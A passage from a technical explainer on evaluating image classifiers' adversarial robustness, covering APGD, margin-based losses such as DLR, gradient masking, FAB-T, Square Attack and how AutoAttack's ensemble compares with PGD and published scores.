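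APGD doesn't escape every local maximum. From the random start (0.08, −0.02), its first step leads to (0.1, −0.1), the same local maximum where PGD got stuck, and it stays there whatever its step size. APGD therefore still needs random restarts or a different loss.

### How cross-entropy can lose its gradient

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). It changes at the rate −(1 − p_y) as the correct class's logit rises and at the rate pᵢ as another logit zᵢ rises, which explains the weights in the gradient given earlier. Since the wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, that gradient simplifies to

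∇ₓCE = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

The loss gradient moves the image towards each wrong class with a weight equal to that class's probability. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability close to 1, all of these weights are close to 0.

In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient wouldn't hurt a sign attack, because it has the same signs as a large one. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero. PGD then stays at its starting point for the whole run, and the tester records the image as having survived.

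How small the weights get depends on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on the classifier's answers. Take an image with logits (5, 3, 1, 0), where the first class is correct, and multiply the logits by 10 or 100:

| Logits | Probability of the second class | 1 − p_y in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.117 | 0.138 |
| 50, 30, 10, 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| 500, 300, 100, 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, rounded to 0 | 0 |

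Single precision is the usual 32-bit number format, and the smallest positive number it can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. In the last row, every wrong class's probability is below this, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. In the middle row, the wrong classes' weights are tiny but still nonzero, while p_y rounds to 1. Code that computes −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y separately therefore gets zero for that term, and the attack pushes the second class's logit up without pushing the correct class's logit down.

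Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculate how much the highest logit must exceed the second-highest for the gradient to vanish completely. The gap is about 16.6 in half precision, 103 in single precision and 744 in double precision. Most adversarially trained models stay well below the single-precision limit. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, all the gaps were under about 10.

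A CIFAR-10 network that Matan Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 is far above the limit, with gaps in the thousands for many images. Croce and Hein attacked it with 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy at ε = 0.031, using 1,000 test images, then repeated the attack with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing the logits changes none of the classifier's answers, so true robust accuracy is the same in all four cases. With the original logits, nearly all entries of the gradient were zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate score.

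On the full test set, this model's accuracy on clean images was 81.30%. With cross-entropy and the original logits, six versions of PGD and APGD all lowered it to 78.94%. The step size made no difference because the gradient was almost zero. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the negative margin, PGD lowered the accuracy to about 40%. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial perturbations exist.

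Models not designed as defences can have a milder form of the problem. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained several image classifiers without weight decay or any other penalty on large weights. Large weights inflate the logits, and many of the images on which attacks failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. The best simple remedy was to aim the attack at the second most likely class, which makes the loss large again. At ε = 4/255, this lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD, and from 28.66% to 9.93% under FGSM. The absolute changes under PGD were small because these models had little robustness to begin with, but almost all the robustness that PGD had measured in that model came from the loss. The remedy made less difference to models trained with weight decay.

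### Losses built on the margin

The CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the negative of the margin:

CW = −z_y + max_{i≠y} zᵢ

Its gradient is the gradient of the strongest wrong class's logit minus that of the correct class's logit. Neither part has a probability as its weight, so the gradient doesn't fade as the classifier becomes more confident. The loss still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient as well. Their DLR loss (Difference of Logits Ratio) removes the dependence on scale by dividing by another logit difference:

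DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) is the highest logit and z_(3) the third highest. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5, and adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the loss either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classification is correct and, like the CW loss, is positive only when the classification is wrong.

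The three losses can rank the same perturbations differently. Suppose one perturbation changes the logits from (5, 3, 1, 0) to (4, 3, 2.9, 0), and another changes them to (4, 3, 0, 0):

| Logits after the perturbation | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2.9, 0 | 0.54 | −1 | −0.91 |
| 4, 3, 0, 0 | 0.34 | −1 | −0.25 |

Cross-entropy is higher for the first perturbation, where two wrong classes take probability away from the correct one. The CW loss is the same for both, since it depends only on the strongest wrong class. The DLR loss is higher for the second, where one wrong class is well ahead of the others. Croce and Hein chose the denominator to have this effect, because an attack needs only one wrong class to overtake the correct one. The drawback is that the DLR loss can rise just because the third logit falls, even if the margin doesn't change.

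All three losses are untargeted, so the attack climbs towards whichever wrong classes are ahead at the time. As Gowal and colleagues showed with linear classifiers, these may not be the classes that can win within the perturbation limit. To aim at one chosen class t, Croce and Hein use

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The denominator has to change because t can be the class with the third-highest logit. With the old denominator, the numerator and denominator would then both be z_y − z_(3) as long as the classifier is right, so the loss would be constant at −1 and its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this, although the loss then needs at least four classes. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), with the first class correct, the loss is −0.44 when t is the second class, −0.89 when it is the third and −1.11 when it is the fourth.

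APGD-T, the version in AutoAttack, runs APGD on this loss once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. Croce and Hein compared it with five restarts of APGD on the untargeted DLR loss. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, APGD-T gave a lower score for 35 of 36 models, by up to 12.5 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours APGD-T, which used nine runs of 100 iterations, almost twice as many as the untargeted version. On MNIST, the untargeted version was stronger on six of nine models despite using fewer iterations.

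### Can rescaling repair cross-entropy?

Margin-based losses leave out most of the logits. To include them all, Yu and Xu returned to cross-entropy. Their MIFPE loss divides the logits by the gap between the highest and second highest before computing cross-entropy, so the rescaled gap is always 1. The code treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Like DLR, the loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, but every class still contributes to it.

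They chose a gap of 1 because it worked well in experiments. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the best value instead. If the original gap is Δ and the rescaled gap is t, the logits are multiplied by c = t/Δ. While the classifier's answer is right, the most important term is the gradient of the second-highest logit minus the highest, weighted by c(1 − p₁), where p₁ is the correct class's probability after rescaling. The analysis assumes a fixed worst-case rounding error, so the relative error is smallest where this weight is largest. The weight approaches zero if t is too large, because p₁ approaches 1, or too small, because c approaches 0.

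With two classes, the weight is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which is highest at t ≈ 1.28. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the best t is about 1.08, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change it. The resulting loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates t before every step and uses a different formula once the image is misclassified.

Yu and colleagues tested each loss in a single untargeted PGD run of 100 iterations, with momentum and a shrinking step size. These are the robust accuracies (%) of four CIFAR-10 models, with the AutoAttack scores from RobustBench for comparison:

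| Model | CE | CW | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled data | 61.60 | 60.47 | 60.67 | 59.73 | 59.70 | 59.53 |
| Overfitting | 56.85 | 55.22 | 55.97 | 53.67 | 53.66 | 53.42 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |

On the first three models, one run with either rescaled loss came within 0.4 percentage points of AutoAttack, which uses at least 4,900 iterations. T-MIFPE, which takes its scaling value from the theory instead of using 1, improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points in this table and was slightly weaker on both ImageNet models. On the model of Atzmon and colleagues, the plain CW loss did just as well. On the MMA model, T-MIFPE still left a gap of more than 7 points, so something other than the scale of the logits must have limited the attack.

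Cross-entropy can certainly underflow, but it is less clear that rounding errors explain why rescaling also helps on models with small logits, as both papers argue. Yu and Xu attacked the TRADES model in half, single and double precision, and PGD's score hardly changed. They conclude that higher precision isn't a practical fix. But rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in double precision than in single, so the attack should have improved if these errors were the main obstacle.

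A likelier explanation is that rescaling changes how much weight each class has in the gradient. Suppose an attack has almost succeeded, with logits of 5 for the correct class and 4.9 and 4.5 for the next two. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the second class has only 1.5 times the weight of the third. Dividing the logits by the gap of 0.1 raises this ratio to about 55, so the attack concentrates on the class closest to overtaking the correct one. This would fit another observation by Yu and Xu, who looked at images on which PGD fooled the classifier with MIFPE but not with cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the margin fell close to zero in the first few iterations and then stayed just above it, whereas with MIFPE it kept falling and became negative.

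### How much stronger is APGD than PGD?

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 models trained to be robust under an ℓ∞ limit. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Each version had 100 iterations and five restarts, as did APGD. For each loss, the table gives the number of models on which APGD beat the best of the six, and the average robust accuracy over all 43. The PGD average is for the version with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which most often gave the lowest robust accuracy of the six.

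| Loss | Models on which APGD beat all six | Average under APGD | Average under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 32 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| CW | 37 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

The best of six PGD versions is a demanding baseline, because a tester would have to run all six to find it. Still, APGD's gains were small on models with ordinary adversarial training. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, APGD with cross-entropy lowered measured accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.72 percentage points more than the best version of PGD.

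Changing the loss affected average accuracy more than changing the step size. With APGD, switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by about 5.5 points, but more than half of that drop came from three models, one of which fell from 85.58% to below 1%. Cross-entropy was stronger on several ordinary adversarially trained models. For example, it lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.56%, while DLR lowered it only to about 46%. The argument for DLR over CW also depends on the worst cases. When each loss was used with its strongest attack, CW was up to 21 points weaker than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points stronger. The choice of loss made little difference for models trained under an ℓ2 limit.

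Most of the models on which APGD lost have something in common: PGD did best on them with the extreme step size of 2ε. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under cross-entropy for one ordinary model and three of these exceptions, with PGD run without momentum:

| CIFAR-10 model | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 61.86 | 63.15 | 61.47 |
| Zhang and Wang (2019) | 66.79 | 57.31 | 62.03 |
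| Kim and Wang (2020) | 58.24 | 51.29 | 54.80 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019), second model | 69.10 | 61.03 | 67.77 |

With a step of 2ε, each colour value with a nonzero gradient goes to one edge of its range, wherever it was before. PGD therefore jumps between corners of the ℓ∞ box, and the gradient's signs at one corner determine the next. Croce and Hein describe this as an "informed random search". It climbs a smooth loss poorly, which is why it does worse on the first model. They suspect that the defences in the other three models distort the loss so much that following the gradient uphill doesn't help, and trying many distant points works better. APGD also starts with steps of 2ε, but momentum dampens its jumps and the checkpoints then shorten them, which probably explains why its scores fall between those of the two PGD versions.

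Even the random search greatly overestimated the robust accuracy of these models. The full AutoAttack ensemble, which includes attacks that depend less on the gradient of the loss, lowered their accuracy to 36.64%, 34.22% and 26.93%.

Doldo and colleagues dispute that APGD is the stronger attack. They object that the PGD runs in the original comparison wasted iterations in loops, when they could have moved to a new random start as soon as a loop began. The objection is fair, but such restarts hardly lowered the score in their own tests. They also report that PGD with a step of ε/4 beat APGD on five of seven CIFAR models, on four of them by 7 to 11 points. For one of those four, the model of Carmon and colleagues, they report 69.35% under APGD and 62.02% under PGD. Their PGD score is close to Croce and Hein's 61.86%, but their APGD score is almost 8 points above Croce and Hein's 61.47%. A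 gap that large on a public model suggests a problem with their APGD runs, which may also explain the other three large differences. On the remaining three models, the two attacks were within about 1.2 points of each other.

Attacks that shrink the step on a fixed schedule challenge APGD's design more seriously. Yu and colleagues ran such an attack on cross-entropy with the same momentum and initial step of 2ε as APGD, but their step then fell towards zero regardless of progress. Six ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ limit appear both in these runs and in Croce and Hein's tests of a single 100-iteration run of APGD on cross-entropy. The fixed schedule gave the lower score on all six, by 0.07 to 0.16 points. These differences are only 7 to 16 images out of 10,000 and could come from details of the set-up, but they give no sign that APGD gains anything on such models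 by waiting for progress to slow before it shortens its steps.

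## Why does AutoAttack combine four attacks?

APGD follows the gradient better than PGD does, but this only helps if the gradient points toward images the classifier gets wrong. On some models the gradient is zero, random or misleading, and attacks that follow the gradient of a loss can all fail on the same images. AutoAttack therefore combines two versions of APGD with two attacks that search differently. FAB-T uses gradients to estimate where the classifier's answer changes, and Square Attack tries random changes to the image without using gradients.

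### How a model can mask its gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable. They call the effect "obfuscated gradients" and distinguish three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The classifier may contain an operation that has no useful derivative, or rounding errors may corrupt the computation, as they do with very large logits.
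- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence transforms the input at random or uses a randomised network. A single gradient is then a poor guide to what works on average.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur in very deep computations. A typical cause is a defence that runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output back in as the next input.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences in the study, shatters gradients by replacing each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the value 0.53 becomes 1111100000, since it is above 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 but not above 0.6. A tiny change to the value doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But lowering the value by 8/255, to 0.499, changes the row to 1111000000, so an attacker can still change what the network receives even though the gradient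 is zero.

Athalye and colleagues found a way round each form. For shattered gradients, the attacker runs the defence normally in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If a preprocessing step hardly alters the image, the attacker can simply treat its derivative as 1. The attacker handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and long loops by rewriting the input in terms of another variable so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

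They tried these methods on nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely, reducing accuracy to 0% on four and to 5% and 9% on the other two, and broke the seventh partly, reducing its accuracy to 55%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

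These methods work only after someone has studied the defence and found the operation that spoils the gradient. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without first studying the defence, so they looked for attacks that fail for different reasons than PGD does.

According to Athalye and colleagues, a tester should also suspect gradient masking if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random sampling finds adversarial perturbations that a gradient attack missed. It is also a bad sign if a larger ε doesn't make the attack succeed more often, or if some images survive when ε has no limit, since an unlimited attacker can replace any image with a different one. AutoAttack tests for one of these signs every time it runs. If the black-box Square Attack breaks many images that survived the three white-box attacks, gradient masking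 is probably the reason.

### FAB-T: looking for the nearest boundary

PGD takes the limit ε as given and looks for a high loss inside it. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. The tester compares the perturbation's size with ε afterwards, so one run gives a robust accuracy for every ε.

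FAB-T is the targeted version. Let h = z_t − z_y be the lead of a target class t over the correct class y. On the clean image h is negative, and where it reaches zero the two classes are tied. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute h and its gradient at the current image, and treat h as if it were linear. The points where this linear function is zero form a flat surface, which serves as an estimate of the boundary between the two classes.
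2. Find the point on this surface closest to the current image, and the point on it closest to the original image, counting only valid pixel values.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points. The second gets a weight of at most 10% on CIFAR-10, and it keeps the search from drifting further from the original than necessary. FAB-T also goes 5% beyond each point, which helps it to cross the real boundary.
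4. If the new image fools the classifier, save it if it is the closest one so far, then go 10% of the way back towards the original.

After the last iteration, the attack interpolates three times between the best adversarial image and the original to bring the result a little closer to the boundary. The target class only guides the search, so any other wrong class the classifier predicts along the way also counts.

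For example, suppose the perturbation is a single number t and the target's lead is h = −1.08 + 30t + 200t². The boundary is at t = 0.03, just inside a limit of 8/255 ≈ 0.0314.

| Stage | t | Lead of the target class | Fools the classifier? | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | −1.08 | no | yes |
| First iteration | 0.0378 | 0.340 | yes | no |
| Step back | 0.0340 | 0.172 | yes | no |
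| Second iteration | 0.0300 | 0.002 | yes | yes |

At the clean image, h has a slope of 30, so the linear estimate puts the boundary at 1.08/30 = 0.036, and going 5% further gives 0.0378. FAB-T now has an adversarial image, but it is slightly too far from the clean image to count. After the step back, the slope is 43.6, and the second estimate of the boundary is almost exact.

Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 would multiply both h and its slope by 1,000, so the estimated boundary would not move. FAB-T therefore avoids the scaling problem that can make attacks on cross-entropy fail. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Tianyu Pang and colleagues that relied on a new training loss instead of adversarial training. At ε = 8/255, PGD on cross-entropy left the network's accuracy at 90.2%. After they divided the logits by a million, PGD lowered accuracy to 12.9% with a step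 size of ε/10 and to 2.5% with ε/2. FAB, which has no step size to choose, lowered it to 0.3% with the original logits.

FAB-T still depends on the gradients of the logits, and it fails when they don't point towards the boundary. The clearest example is the k-winners-take-all defence, which keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A small change to the input can change which activations are kept, making the classifier's output jump. On a CIFAR-10 model with this defence, FAB-T left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%.

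### Square Attack: random search without gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed a black-box attack that sees only the classifier's scores. For an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colour channels by ε, with a random sign for each.
2. Pick a random square in the image. For each colour channel, pick a sign at random and set the perturbation in the whole square to +ε or −ε.
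3. Run the classifier once. Keep the change if the margin fell, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the attack runs out of queries.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as APGD's steps do. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover about 80% of the image, or 29 × 29 pixels of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. Their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, so the last squares are 4 × 4 pixels.

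Square Attack keeps every colour value at one edge of its allowed range, apart from clipping at black and white. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually look that way. The attack changes squares because an image classifier's first layer typically slides a small filter across the image, and a filter responds most strongly if the changed area covers it completely. A 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete positions of a 3 × 3 filter. A 4 × 9 rectangle has the same area but contains only 14, and a 2 × 18 strip contains none. They prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square (or the nearest shape to one) contains the most complete filter positions.

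The shape greatly affects how many queries the attack needs. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.05, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, each with its own random signs.

Square Attack uses random search, so bad gradients don't affect it. Two logit-penalty defences had appeared robust to PGD until Mosbach and colleagues ran it from 10,000 random starts. On the MNIST model with logit squeezing, one run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries lowered accuracy to 2.6%, compared with 5.0% for PGD with all its restarts. On the model with clean logit pairing, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 6.1% and PGD lowered it to 4.1%. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations has masked gradients under an ℓ2 limit. At an ℓ2 limit of 2.0, its accuracy was 59.8% after PGD with 100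 restarts and 16.7% after one run of Square Attack.

Not using gradients makes Square Attack much less effective on ordinary models. It left the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues with 53.10% accuracy, almost nine points more than APGD-T did.

### The recipe and what it costs

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in a fixed order, with no settings to choose. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) counts each attack's forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute a gradient.

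| Attack | Settings | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
| APGD-T | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes | 900 | 900 |
| FAB-T | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

FAB-T needs two forward passes per iteration, one to linearise the boundary and one to check whether the new image fools the classifier. The final interpolation adds three more passes for each target class.

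The total is 9,727 passes for one image, about 240 times as many as a single run of PGD with 20 steps. Square Attack accounts for just over half of them and APGD-CE for 2%. Only images that withstand all four attacks need this many, because AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Robust models therefore take longer to test than weak ones.

Testers with more time can use AutoAttack+, described in the code's documentation, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It adds untargeted APGD on the DLR loss and untargeted FAB, and runs all the untargeted white-box attacks with five restarts.

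### Why aim at nine classes?

The first version of AutoAttack used FAB and the DLR version of APGD in untargeted form. Croce and Hein replaced both with targeted versions in August 2020, partly to save computation. At every iteration, untargeted FAB estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class and steps toward the nearest one. This requires a separate gradient for every class, which means a thousand on ImageNet. The targeted version, FAB-T, needs only the gradient of z_t − z_y, so the computation it requires depends on the number of targets, not the number of classes.

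As with APGD, the targeted version of FAB was stronger on colour photographs but weaker on MNIST. FAB-T gave a lower score than untargeted FAB on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models, by up to 4.7 points, while untargeted FAB was stronger on eight of nine MNIST models. Croce and Hein still chose the targeted versions of both attacks, because Square Attack was stronger than either of them on MNIST.

APGD-CE stayed untargeted. Cross-entropy is the loss that most researchers use, and the untargeted form did best against randomised defences.

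FAB-T targets the same classes as APGD-T, the nine wrong ones with the highest logits on the clean image. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, and Melamed and colleagues object that the highest logits are a poor way to choose among them. Suppose one class's logit is 1 below the correct class's, and the attack can close that gap at a rate of 20 per unit of perturbation, so it needs a perturbation of about 0.05. Another class's logit is 2 below, but the attack can close that gap at a rate of 100, so 0.02 is enough. The second class is the better target even though its logit is lower.

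MALT takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, divides each one's gap from the correct class's logit by the size of the corresponding gradient, and runs APGD-T on the nine classes with the smallest results. FAB uses the same kind of ratio to estimate the distance to a boundary. In one ImageNet example, AutoAttack failed while MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit. On the robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models tested, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more, with 1,900 passes instead of 9,727. So on datasets with many classes, choosing better targets can make up for dropping the other three attacks, at least on models without masked gradients.

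### Why the ensemble can beat its best attack

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, as in the earlier example with ten images. The ensemble's gain over its strongest attack therefore depends on whether the attacks fail on the same images.

Combining the attacks gave a large gain on one of the CIFAR-10 models of Wang and Zhang (2019). The model's accuracy was 59.09% under APGD-CE, 33.61% under APGD-T, 31.19% under FAB-T, 64.22% under Square Attack and 29.35% under the ensemble. FAB-T failed on 3,119 of the 10,000 test images, but at least one other attack succeeded on 184 of these. APGD-T failed on 3,361 images, and at least one other attack succeeded on 426 of them. Running only FAB-T, the best single attack on this model, would have overstated the accuracy by almost two percentage points.

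Carmon and colleagues' model is an ordinary adversarially trained classifier. Its robust accuracy was 59.54% under APGD-T and 59.53% under the full ensemble. The other three attacks caused an error on only one of the thousands of images the model classified correctly under APGD-T.

The ensemble also protects against the complete failure of a single attack. For each attack, the table shows the model in Croce and Hein's main results on which that attack fell furthest behind the best of the four. The scores are robust accuracies.

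| Attack | Model | Its score | Best attack's score | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-T | k-winners-take-all | 32.34% | 20.44% (Square Attack) | 11.9 |
| FAB-T | k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 20.44% (Square Attack) | 58.8 |
| Square Attack | Chan and colleagues (2020) | 71.43% | 0.53% (APGD-T) | 70.9 |
| APGD-CE | Pang and colleagues (2020) | 89.48% | 0.00% (APGD-T and FAB-T) | 89.5 |

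APGD-T is the safest choice for someone who can run only one attack. The figure for Square Attack somewhat overstates its strength, because the main results leave out a few CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at less common perturbation limits. On one of these, with ε = 0.02, accuracy was 88.55% under Square Attack and 0.01% under APGD-T.

The ensemble reduced the k-winners-take-all model's accuracy to 18.50%, almost two points lower than Square Attack did alone. The white-box attacks did badly on this model, but they still found adversarial examples for some images that Square Attack's random search had missed.

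### Which attacks earn their cost?

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, measured what each attack adds by running AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recording the success rate after adding each attack. They tested three adversarially trained models and one that used k-winners-take-all. The table shows the percentage of images broken at ε = 8/255, and the average number of passes per image on the WideResNet.

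| Attacks | WideResNet | PreActResNet | XCiT (a vision transformer) | k-winners-take-all | Passes (WideResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 65.6 | 196 |
| and APGD-T | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 1,440 |
| and FAB-T | 32.2 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 76.7 | 3,290 |
| and Square Attack | 32.2 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 86.3 | 6,683 |

On the three adversarially trained models, FAB-T and Square Attack together broke one additional image out of 3,000. They took up nearly 80% of the passes on the WideResNet and raised the running time from about 9 minutes to 41. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, they broke no additional images on any of the three. On the k-winners-take-all model, FAB-T again broke none, but Square Attack broke another 9.6% of the images.

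With 1,000 images per model, the study can't detect gains much smaller than 0.1 points. Croce and Hein used 10,000 images, enough to detect smaller gains. On the 15 most robust of the 25 CIFAR-10 models they tested at 8/255, the ensemble's estimate of robust accuracy was at most 0.30 points lower than that of APGD-T alone, and the difference was usually less than 0.1. The ensemble lowered the estimate by more than a point on four models, two of them by Wang and Zhang. On all four, APGD-CE had overestimated robust accuracy by at least 20 points.

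Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full ensemble for cases where the tester suspects gradient masking. But researchers who propose a new defence are often the last to suspect masking, and Square Attack is the part of the ensemble that provides evidence of it. A compromise that takes less compute would be to run Square Attack on a few hundred of the images that survive APGD. On the k-winners-take-all model it broke about 41% of the survivors, so even a small sample would have exposed the problem.

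The results on colour photographs also don't hold for every dataset. Croce and Hein tested eight MNIST models that kept some robustness, and the ensemble measured robust accuracy between 0.8 and 5.6 points lower than APGD-T did. Nearly all of this difference came from Square Attack, which alone gave a robust accuracy no more than 0.16 points above the ensemble's on any of the models. Most of these models had ordinary adversarial training, so a tester following the recommendation might well have left Square Attack out.

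The case for FAB-T is weaker. It was the strongest single attack on a handful of CIFAR-10 models from 2019 and 2020, most of which had distorted gradients, and it added almost nothing on other models. Some researchers already leave it out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) does so on the grounds that it posed no threat to the models tested. The paper's scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, but it also used fewer steps for the other attacks, which may explain the whole difference.

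Other researchers have tried to replace the attacks with stronger ones. *SDM* (2026) presents a single attack that came within 0.25 points of AutoAttack on average, with 15–20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with this attack made the ensemble 0.41 points stronger. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) describes another ensemble that is faster and more effective than AutoAttack but works only in the white-box setting. Neither result changes the argument for keeping a gradient-free attack, because a gradient-based attack can do very well on average and still fail on a defence that masks gradients.

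Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to fixing the ensemble in advance. AutoAttack uses the same amount of computation whether the tester has an hour or a week, and its output doesn't show how much better a different set of attacks would have done. They start from a large pool of attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest perturbation. A greedy algorithm then builds the ensemble by repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per pass. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes out of a possible 1,000, because running them longer rarely improves the result.

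They tested these ensembles on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences not used to select them. They judged performance against the best result from the whole pool at every perturbation size, not just the usual ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, an ensemble with 4,000 passes did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 of the 13.

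## How far apart are PGD and AutoAttack scores, and what does the gap reveal?

On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, a strong version of PGD gives a robust accuracy one to four points above AutoAttack's. On some models the gap is tens of points, and on one it is almost 90. Both scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, so a gap proves that PGD missed adversarial perturbations. The gap doesn't show why, but the scores of the individual attacks often do.

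### Published scores against AutoAttack scores

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. The median reduction was about 4 percentage points, but it was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of those. For the exception, the published figure was 52.81% and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. That model's designers had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 gradient steps per image.

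Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, using a version of AutoAttack that averaged each gradient over 20 computations. All nine scores fell below the published ones, seven of them by more than 10 points.

These reductions combine two effects. A published score depends on how well the designers attacked their own model: which loss they chose, how many steps they ran, and sometimes which subset of test images they used. To separate this from the difference between the attacks themselves, we can insert APGD-CE, the part of AutoAttack closest to the PGD attack that most papers use:

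published − AutoAttack = (published − APGD-CE) + (APGD-CE − AutoAttack)

For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, 2.29 of the 3.00 points come from the settings of the original test and 0.71 from the gap between APGD-CE and AutoAttack. For a model by Leslie Rice and colleagues (2020), the same two parts are 1.00 and 3.58 points, for a total of 4.58. The first part can also be negative. Zhang and Xu (2020) published 68.7% for their model, while APGD-CE gave 71.40% and AutoAttack 36.45%. Their own attack was slightly stronger than APGD-CE, but its score was still more than 30 points above AutoAttack's.

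APGD-CE alone gave a lower score than the published one for 21 of the 49 models, while APGD-T did so for 45. Better step sizes on the cross-entropy loss would therefore have corrected fewer than half of the published scores.

### The two attacks can rank models in opposite orders

The table shows six CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. Two are by Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2020), who trained both with their own loss and added adversarial training to one.

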